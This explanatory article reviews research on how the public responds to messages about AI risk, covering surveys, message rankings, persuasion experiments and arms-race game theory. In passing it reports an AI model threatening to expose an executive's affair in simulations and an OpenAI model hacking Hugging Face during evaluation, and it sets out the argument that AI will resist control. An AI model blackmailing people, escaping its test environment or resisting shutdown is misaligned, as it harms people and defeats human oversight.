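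## Eighteen short messages ranked by what would move people to act

Job loss also came first when campaigners looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, reports a survey of 1,063 Americans that tested 18 messages on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach is from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

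They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages about equally long so that length would not affect the ranking. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

### How choices become a ranking

In the MaxDiff test, each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. A participant therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18), and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

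The simplest score subtracts the rejections from the wins. Suppose people picked a message as the most compelling on 1,100 of its 3,500 appearances and as the least compelling on 600. Its score is

(1,100 − 600) / 3,500 ≈ 0.14.

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

This count is a little unfair to a message that happened to appear beside strong rivals. Analysts therefore usually fit a model in which each message *i* has a strength *u*ᵢ, and the chance that someone picks it as the best of four is

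P(best = *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / [exp(*u*₁) + exp(*u*₂) + exp(*u*₃) + exp(*u*₄)].

If the four strengths are 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 5.74. People would pick the strongest message 2.72 / 5.74 ≈ 47% of the time and the weakest about 6% of the time. Reversing the signs of the strengths in the same formula gives the chance that people pick each message as the worst. A computer then searches for the 18 strengths that best fit everyone's choices.

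The ranking is purely relative because adding 3 to every strength multiplies the top and bottom of the formula's fraction by the same number, which cancels out.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk ranked last.

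Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. The line about the therapist did so badly that it lowered the mental health theme's average from zero to below zero. Better wording might have helped the existential risk theme too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style. For jobs and children, messages that stated a risk did better than appeals to consensus or emotional stories, so a warning could do well on the right subject.

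The ranking also varied between groups.

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | More receptive to messages about inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | More receptive to messages about mental health |
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Strongest response to messages about children and jobs |
| Women | More receptive than men to messages about children |
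| Trump voters | More receptive to messages about weapons of mass destruction |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-ranked theme "across all demographics". That is an exaggeration, since it ranked second from last in some groups and fourth among the youngest adults. But a representative sample of this size includes only about 120 people aged 18 to 24, so their ranking could easily be off by a place or two.

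The researchers also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. They used a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, which the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* had announced that July. On each of 15 questions, participants placed themselves between two opposing statements. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine questions that people tended to answer alike into a few broad scales, then used a clustering model to sort people with similar positions on those scales into 20 groups. They singled out five groups that were worried about AI or had jobs exposed to it, and that also had a habit of civic action. They recommend two of these in particular.

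The researchers call one group Tech-Positive Urbanites, educated and keen users of AI who protest more than most people and fear for their own jobs. The other group, the World Guardians, is older and better off. Its members vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations, but feel fairly secure in their own work. The researchers estimate that there are 20 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31 million World Guardians across the five countries.

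The researchers selected the two groups for their readiness to act, so that readiness is not a finding. The paper also calls them particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms, but it does not report how either group ranked the 18 messages.

### From a ranking to a petition

The MaxDiff test had no control group, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether anyone signed a petition. They asked participants which messages would make them most likely to act, but in the RFBerlin experiment far fewer people signed a petition than had said they would.

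The researchers' own focus groups cast doubt on the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A bookkeeper who fears that AI will replace her might pick the jobs message every time she sees it and still respond by taking an evening course.

All four researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns. They expected messages about extinction to do badly, and they chose the three that were included. But they believe the danger is real and say that early warnings about it moved them to act.

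Randomised experiments are a better test. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the research group Social Change Lab promised evidence that campaigners could use immediately. The resulting trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job loss 58 and extinction 14. The index seems to set the most mobilising harm at 100, so the score of 14 does not show the absolute size of the extinction text's effect.

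Extinction came last in both the United States and Britain, in tests that used quite different methods, which makes the result much more convincing than the American test alone. The case for leading with jobs is weaker, because job loss was only moderately mobilising in Britain, and environmental harm, which came first there, was not one of the six American themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use everyday harms to win laws that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, outrage over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot might lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could apply to far more dangerous systems. But they concede that a campaign could end up winning only age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to stop an AI from helping someone make a biological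 weapon. They compare the strategy to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, and describe the comparison as a guide rather than a prediction.

### Three explanations for extinction's last place

The researchers' first explanation comes from terror management theory, which describes how people cope psychologically with knowing they will die. According to the theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people keep down by defending their self-esteem and existing worldview. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention, but listeners then protect themselves by dismissing it.

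The MaxDiff results don't fit this explanation well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people in huge numbers, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. In the focus groups, people repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Tannenbaum and colleagues' review of fear appeals also found no support for the theory.

The researchers discuss one awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed public opinion. They explain its effect by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This may explain why the film was believable, but it doesn't reconcile the film's success with the argument about death, since familiar images of burning cities should have made viewers more anxious about dying.

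Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. It explains why people reject detailed forecasts better than why they rejected these messages, which were short and had little room for an argument about growth. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, it would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as long. Someone who expected each six months to add only as much as the first would predict an increase to only 11 times the original length, and would probably find a forecast of rapidly self-improving AI absurd.

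The last explanation is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through a machine takeover, but a parent can easily imagine losing a child. The explanation also draws on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

The researchers cite Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. The timing suggests that a concrete story about one person drew attention to regulation. But people who search for a topic may not go on to campaign about it, and the researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile.

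Personal relevance can't be the whole explanation. In both the Blue Rose survey and the RFBerlin experiment, people seemed more concerned about what AI would do to society than about their own prospects. The World Guardians, whom Trippenbach and colleagues recommend as an audience, worry more about other people's futures than about their own jobs. A danger may need to be easy to picture, whether or not it threatens the person picturing it. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three explanations applies to AI.

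### What people say when they disagree

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement warning about extinction from AI, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers of the 342 people who disagreed. One answer could contain several reasons.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
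|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which probably encouraged the most common reason, that other problems mattered more. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others thought climate change was more urgent. People who object to the comparison don't necessarily think AI is safe, and may still want it regulated. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% compared with 28%).

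Many of the other reasons are factual beliefs. One person thought extinction was remote because Apple's Siri voice assistant could not reliably take dictation, an objection that has become weaker since 2023. Another asked why nobody could simply shut off the computer. A campaigner could try to answer these objections, but a one-line message is too short to do so.

Only about ten people blamed science fiction, which should reassure campaigners who avoid the subject because they fear sounding like a film. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, weighted to represent the US population, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Existential risk could therefore come last in a MaxDiff test even though most participants took it seriously, as long as they found other messages more compelling.

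These answers can't rule out terror management theory, because people who avoid thinking about death would seldom say so and might not know it. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may make up reasons after the fact. But the answers do show that the disagreement has ordinary explanations, such as different priorities and different beliefs about what AI can do.

### Did concern about losing control halve?

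People who want campaigners to stop talking about extinction sometimes say that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and they cite Seismic as the source. If this were true, it would suggest that the warnings of 2023 had failed badly or even backfired.

The 67% and 36% figures do not appear to be comparable. The Seismic survey ran only once, in June 2025, so the 67% must come from an earlier survey of different people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose lead author works for Seismic, says that concern has held steady at around 60%, citing a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's own. The same question in one survey can't produce both 36% and 60%, so the 36% probably comes from a differently worded question. For instance, far more people will say they are concerned about losing control than choose it from a list as one of their main worries.

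The Seismic Foundation itself announced in July 2025 that public concern about AI was "about to break into the mainstream", which suggests it had not seen concern collapse. Researchers could show a fall only by asking the same question in the same countries both times. Polls from late 2026 point to rising concern.

### A different list with a different winner

In October 2025, the same month as the MaxDiff test, the research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job loss. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, ranked thirteenth.

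None of the top three was a theme in the MaxDiff test, so jobs ranked first without being compared with its strongest rivals. A retired man who mainly fears a scammer cloning his grandson's voice would have had to choose between jobs, children and four other subjects. The two studies also measured different things, since a person can be very concerned about scams without thinking of them as a reason to write to Congress.

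Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but participants were still at least somewhat concerned about it on average, as they were about everything else on the list except the possible suffering of AI systems. Below the top three, the scores were so close that the exact order means little.

AI relationships came fifteenth, which seems to contradict the Seismic survey, where slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%). This may be because Clearer Thinking told participants about people who had fallen in love with chatbots and did not mention children. In the Seismic survey, 69% of parents worried about their own child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

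Travis M. also found that 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Conservatives and progressives were about equally concerned overall, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

### Five messages in Britain

Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* describes a dial test with many more participants than the usual focus group. Between 27 November and 19 December 2025, 2,911 British adults listened to recordings of five policy messages and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment. The slider started at 50 (neutral). Participants rated each message again after it ended.

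A message about preventing "runaway risks" and keeping AI under human control scored lowest while people were listening. It averaged 53.9 after ten seconds, when the other four were between 61 and 63, and reached only 66.1 by the end. That is still well above neutral, so even the least persuasive message was fairly persuasive, which a MaxDiff test could not have shown.

Participants rated the same message higher once they had time to think, and it scored 77 among the fifth of the public whom Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, nearly all worried about AI. After listening, participants overall gave the lowest rating to a message about innovation and growth (67.1), which had started with the highest. The top three were about making AI companies pay for creative work (75.4), giving an independent regulator the power to switch off unsafe systems (72.7) and protecting workers (72.2).

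Average support for the growth message hardly changed from 68.7 at the end of the recording, although Diffusion says that support "collapsed on reflection". But people became more divided over this reassuring message about AI. The group most optimistic about markets raised its score from 65 to 75, while the Alarmed Populists lowered theirs from 64 to 61.

Diffusion concludes that the best predictor of success is whether a message names who is responsible, describes a concrete harm and offers a clear remedy. That is sensible advice and fits the research on fear appeals, but five messages are far too few to establish it. The copyright message may have won because people dislike seeing artists robbed, regardless of how the message was structured.

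Participants in Diffusion's April 2026 focus groups raised some of the same objections that Rethink Priorities had collected three years earlier. One woman called the extinction argument "scaremongering" and compared it to fears that computers would fail in the year 2000. Another said people could just pull the plug.

A real incident may counter such doubts better than an expert can. In the first round of its American dial tests, in July 2026, Engagious supported its case with warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, which most participants had not heard before. Participants then stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as implausible. The firm also changed other parts of the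 script, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Even in the first round, participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

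## Long arguments about catastrophe, and what makes them believable

An extinction slogan gives a conclusion without the reasons for it. Anyone who wants to supply the reasons needs an article, a talk or a conversation, because the usual argument has about five steps:

1. Companies will build AI that is better than people at nearly everything, including scientific research.
2. Such systems will have goals of their own.
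3. Nobody knows how to make sure that those goals match what people want.
4. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it gains power and stays switched on, so it will resist control.
5. People will not be able to stop it.

A warning about terrorists using AI to make a weapon doesn't need the middle three claims, because the terrorists supply the goal. That might be one reason messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about extinction in the MaxDiff test.

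### Why a chain is hard to sell

Suppose that 80% of an audience accepts each claim, and that accepting one claim makes a person neither more nor less likely to accept the others. The share who accept all five is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. A speaker could win every single point by four to one and still lose two thirds of the room. With seven claims the share would be 21%.

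Independence is a strong assumption, though. The share of the audience that accepts every claim could be as high as 80%, if the same fifth rejects each one, or as low as zero, if a different fifth does each time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs clustered. Some saw AI as a tool that people control, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others saw AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

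Clusters like these raise the share of the audience that accepts all five claims. Suppose each person in one half of the audience has a 95% chance of accepting each claim, and each person in the other half has a 65% chance, so the average is still 80%. Then 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the first half and 0.65⁵ ≈ 12% of the second half accept all five, or 44% of the whole audience. But most of the people who accept all five come from the half that was already inclined to agree.

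People can also accept an argument's conclusion without accepting its steps. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 51% expected the drive for self-preservation, and 35% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved system.

People can be alarmed by an argument without being sure of its steps. A listener who thinks each of five claims is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of the whole chain at 33%, which is far more than Price would let anyone ignore. Some people might call that listener unconvinced, while others might consider a 33% chance of catastrophe an emergency.

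### Three alarming articles

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 from Americans with no background in computer science. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five reading packets. Each packet held seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles.

One packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Participants took a short test after each article, and the researchers kept only those who got at least seven of nine answers right. For the Doomsday packet, that left 97 of 100 participants.

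These 97 readers became more negative about AI's effect on society. Their average rating fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, a tenth of the scale's range. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues assessed these changes with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are if the packet had an effect than if it had none. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence. It was about 37 for confidence in safety testing and 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society.

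The factor for loss of control, the main subject of the five-step argument, was 0.7, which is inconclusive. Agreement with the statements fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, but the researchers used different statements before and after the reading. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions. The second included the claim that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Most people would agree less with the second set regardless of what they had read.

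The other four packets are a better comparison, although Hou and colleagues did not use them that way. They were neutral explanations, two about language models (the technology behind chatbots) and two about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products.

| Change in average rating | Alarming packet | Language model packets | Recommendation packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.13 and +0.13 | +0.10 and +0.05 |
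| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 and +0.27 | +0.16 and +0.13 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.29 and −0.41 | −0.75 and −0.69 |

Agreement about losing control fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read the alarming articles, so those articles may still have raised this worry. The language model packets are the fairer comparison, because people who have just read about film recommendations may find a machine takeover especially far-fetched. But those groups also differ from the alarming one, because the reading test removed 19% of the participants from one of the language model groups and only 3% from the alarming group.

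The first two results look stronger in this comparison because the neutral groups moved the other way. The packet combined an argument, a famous scientist and an account of a model behaving badly, so nobody can tell which part produced the results.

The main experiment compared two versions of each neutral packet, one of which described AI in humanlike terms. That version said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

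Two of those outcomes are relevant to the complaint by Gebru, Bender and their colleagues that such language shifts blame from companies to machines. Participants ranked the user, the company and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, and the humanlike wording did not noticeably change where they ranked either the company or the system. Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure to such language could have an effect that a single session does not.

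### An hour of argument

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised the case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values better than other AI would because they learn from human writing. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

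*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. In the main question, they estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

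The rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates the shift. People chose one of seven ranges, and the medians are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%. The median depends only on the middle person's answer, so a few people changing their answers can move it by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer as before.

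Those who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

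The groups had started with similar estimates, so newcomers were not simply catching up. They also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. However, people reported their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might decide they had known very little before, which alone would produce some of this pattern.

The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and they would include anyone who walked out unimpressed. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have felt they should agree with Soares, who is also one of the study's two authors. The result suggests that interested newcomers can follow the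 long argument, objections included, and come out more worried, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have gone.

An earlier study surveyed a less committed audience. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys in 2023, each with 50 American or Dutch participants, who read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did. But the videos featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so the speakers' fame may have contributed as much to the difference as the video format. This study had no control group either.

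Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction, both before and after the article or video. Afterward, about 40% added AI or moved it higher, which is unsurprising so soon after a message about it. In a discussion below the summary, one of the researchers said that more than 90% of people had not mentioned AI or robots in their first lists, and had typically named climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic. Much of the messages' effect in 2023 may have come from introducing the idea, which is new to fewer people now.

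Many people who work on AI do not know the argument well either. In Field's survey, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea behind the fourth claim, or had heard only the term. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of what rapid progress could bring in the near future; or, as a baseline, a Wired article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

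Concern rose slightly, but no reading had a significant effect. Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews that a short text cannot change. His experiment was too small to establish that, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per group. With groups that size, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, which is twice the average effect of a fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review.

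Some experts' comments suggest that they rejected the argument at its first claim. One called the text a naive extrapolation from a set of data points. Another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A reader who rejects the first claim has no reason to consider the other four.

A conversation can address the specific claim a person doubts, while the writer of an article has to guess it. The best evidence that this helps comes from *Just the Facts* (2026), in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. The conversations reduced belief by about 12 points even when the AI was not told to persuade and simply supplied facts and counterarguments. They were much less effective when it had to persuade without evidence. Cutting its replies to about half the length made no detectable difference, and neither did warning people that it would try to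 change their minds. The parallel with AI risk is loose, because these conversations talked people out of a belief rather than into one. But the results suggest that a long argument persuades through its facts and may not need to be long.

### Who gives the warning

Most listeners cannot check the five claims themselves, so they may judge the person making them. Campaigners often quote the heads of AI companies, reasoning that these people know the technology well and have a strong incentive to play down its dangers, so their warnings should count as admissions.

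Such warnings worked better on liberals than on conservatives in Engagious's first round of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July 2026. The firm does not explain the difference. With any audience, an executive's warning can also sound like advertising, as Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues argued, or like a bid to write the rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, found that 43% said regulations drafted by the industry are mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9% said they are mainly meant to protect the public. Although that question was about regulations, people who suspect the industry's motives there may well suspect them in its warnings too.

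Boston College's *Mobilizing action* describes four experiments with about 55,000 Americans, in which scientists and ordinary citizens were more persuasive than government bodies and companies, especially when scientists and citizens both supported a solution. In two experiments, people chose between policies or products that different groups supported or opposed. The other two measured donations to a data privacy charity and reactions to Facebook advertisements about energy-saving appliances. AI policy was only one of several subjects, which also included vaccines and electric cars, and people were judging solutions, not whether a danger was real. Still, the results give campaigners some reason to quote people other than company executives.

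A consensus message tells people that scientists as a group agree. According to the gateway belief model, such a message changes what people think scientists believe, which then changes their own beliefs and, in turn, their support for action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on the model. The messages made people perceive more agreement among scientists, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

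Hope mattered more among people who thought scientists work well together, and beliefs mattered more among those who doubted it. These effects were indirect, so they share the weakness of Roniger's analysis of fear.

The messages were also about beneficial AI, and a consensus on danger might not work the same way, since it would hardly raise hope. Campaigners would first need a consensus to report. In Field's survey, 43% of the experts thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. A larger share, 77%, wanted researchers to be concerned about such risks, which is closer to a consensus, but only about a tenth of the people he wrote to replied. A message could truthfully say that most of the experts surveyed take the danger seriously, but not that most of them expect a catastrophe. In the MaxDiff test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, appeals to consensus did worse than plain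 statements of risk, at least on jobs and children.

### Something that had already happened

By the August round of dial tests, campaigners had a better example than any executive's warning. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. The disclosure came a week before the July round, but the full extent of the incident became known only between the two rounds. Engagious used the story in place of the executives' warnings on 13 and 20 August. It horrified many participants and made the future risks plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

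The five-step argument suggests why a real case might do so much. A listener no longer has to imagine a system that does something its makers did not want and gets past their controls. Suppose the story raises acceptance of two of the five claims from 80% to 95%. With the other three unchanged and all five independent, the share who accept everything rises from 33% to

0.8³ × 0.95² ≈ 46%.

The story does not support the step from a hacked company to the end of humanity. People also disagree about what it means. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* calls the incident a chain of poor human decisions and objects to describing it as a rogue AI escaping. That is a fair objection to the way people tell the story, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. An argument about catastrophe requires only that a system get out of control, and poor decisions by its makers can cause that.

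Engagious credits the incident with a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no dial scores or participant numbers. The two focus groups in another of the firm's projects, covered in NPR's *We watched 2 focus groups of Georgia swing voters* (2026), had 13 people in total. The August script also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also included an admission that the risks sound like science fiction and Hollywood.

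Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, which is what many campaigners fear, but they took the danger more seriously than the July groups had. Perhaps the films helped them picture the danger, and they believed it because of the incident. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four scripts, with the executives, the incident, both or neither.

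Campaigners may not need the long argument to win support for every policy. The six policies that even unworried participants had supported in July were government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. A person can want most of these because of scams or electricity bills. The argument matters more for a policy that only the risk of catastrophe could justify, such as a worldwide halt to building more capable systems.

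Participants' doubts about the remedies differed by politics. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to flout them or officials to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" These doubts concern response efficacy, or whether a remedy would work. The research on fear appeals suggests that a frightening message should address it.

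Engagious also tested an optimistic script that made the opposing case. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy, and they rejected the idea that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The firm concluded that the script contained many weak arguments, but it was looking for the best case for safety rules and may not have written the strongest opposing script. Some conservative men raised a more serious objection, worrying that nothing would make China regulate itself if the United States did. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

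## Arguments for and against an arms race with China

The conservative men who doubted that China would regulate itself were making a standard argument against restraint in any arms race, that a country may lose if it slows down alone. Campaigners usually answer that the two countries should slow down together. To accept that answer, the public has to follow some game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

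### Why each country might race

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The table shows invented scores for each outcome, with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| US races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 8 points by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is two points better either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 3 points, though both would get 6 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to hold back would not solve it, because each country would still gain by breaking its promise.

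*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security in the AI race as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how intense the rivalry is. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone to work on safety always loses security if its rival carries on. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries.

Adding such a disaster can change the result. Suppose that if either country races, there is a 15% chance that people lose control of AI and each country loses 20 points. Each country's expected loss is then 0.15 × 20 = 3 points in every outcome except the one in which both hold back.

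| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
| US races | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each country now does best by matching the other. If China holds back, the United States gets 6 by holding back and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets −2 by holding back and 0 by racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence. People who want to race often say that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a powerful system would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and would be especially dangerous if its makers lost control of it.

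In a trust dilemma, a country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. In the second table, racing still brings two extra points whatever the other country does. Holding back avoids the three-point loss only if the other country holds back too. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States should do the same when

3 × *p* > 2, or *p* > 67%.

If the disaster subtracted 40 points instead of 20, the expected loss would be 6 points and the necessary probability would fall to 33%. The greater the shared danger, the less the two countries need to trust each other, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could support a treaty even if they were far from perfect.

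*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 15% risk in a more detailed model in which one country may be ahead. Depending on how bad a disaster would be, the model produces both of the situations above and two others. Sometimes the leader pauses, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. But if a disaster would be bad enough, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a pause, but the researchers concede that the conditions for one currently look limited.

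### What a listener has to accept

For this argument to favour cooperation, a listener has to accept three claims:

- The danger is shared, so that winning the race would not protect the winner.
- Each country can check whether the other is holding back.
- Investing more in the race makes cooperation less likely.

As with the longer argument about catastrophe, rejecting one claim can be enough to reject the conclusion.

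*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. War and loss of control would hurt both America and China. But a listener who mainly fears a Chinese victory may conclude that America should race harder. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so American racing might provoke China to join in.

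The claim that compliance could be checked is harder to defend. It is reasonable for the very largest projects but weak for military AI as a whole. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing wants arms control on AI partly because it "intends to cheat", knowing that the United States will mostly obey the rules. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which rivals could easily observe, and that auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further checks. They admit that this would not work for AI in general, because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable. Checking would also become harder if developers could spread the work across many sites or needed far less computing power.

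The claim about investment depends on how the other country reacts. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance that the United States will hold back. If a large American military programme lowers their estimate to 60%, below the 67% needed in the second table, China races. If it lowers the estimate only to 70%, China still holds back, and the United States gets both its programme and Chinese restraint. A person who wants both policies is therefore not necessarily confused. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while both were building them.

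### Three articles about the race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested how Americans respond to arguments for and against an arms race with China. They preregistered their analysis, and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. They published the results in January 2019.

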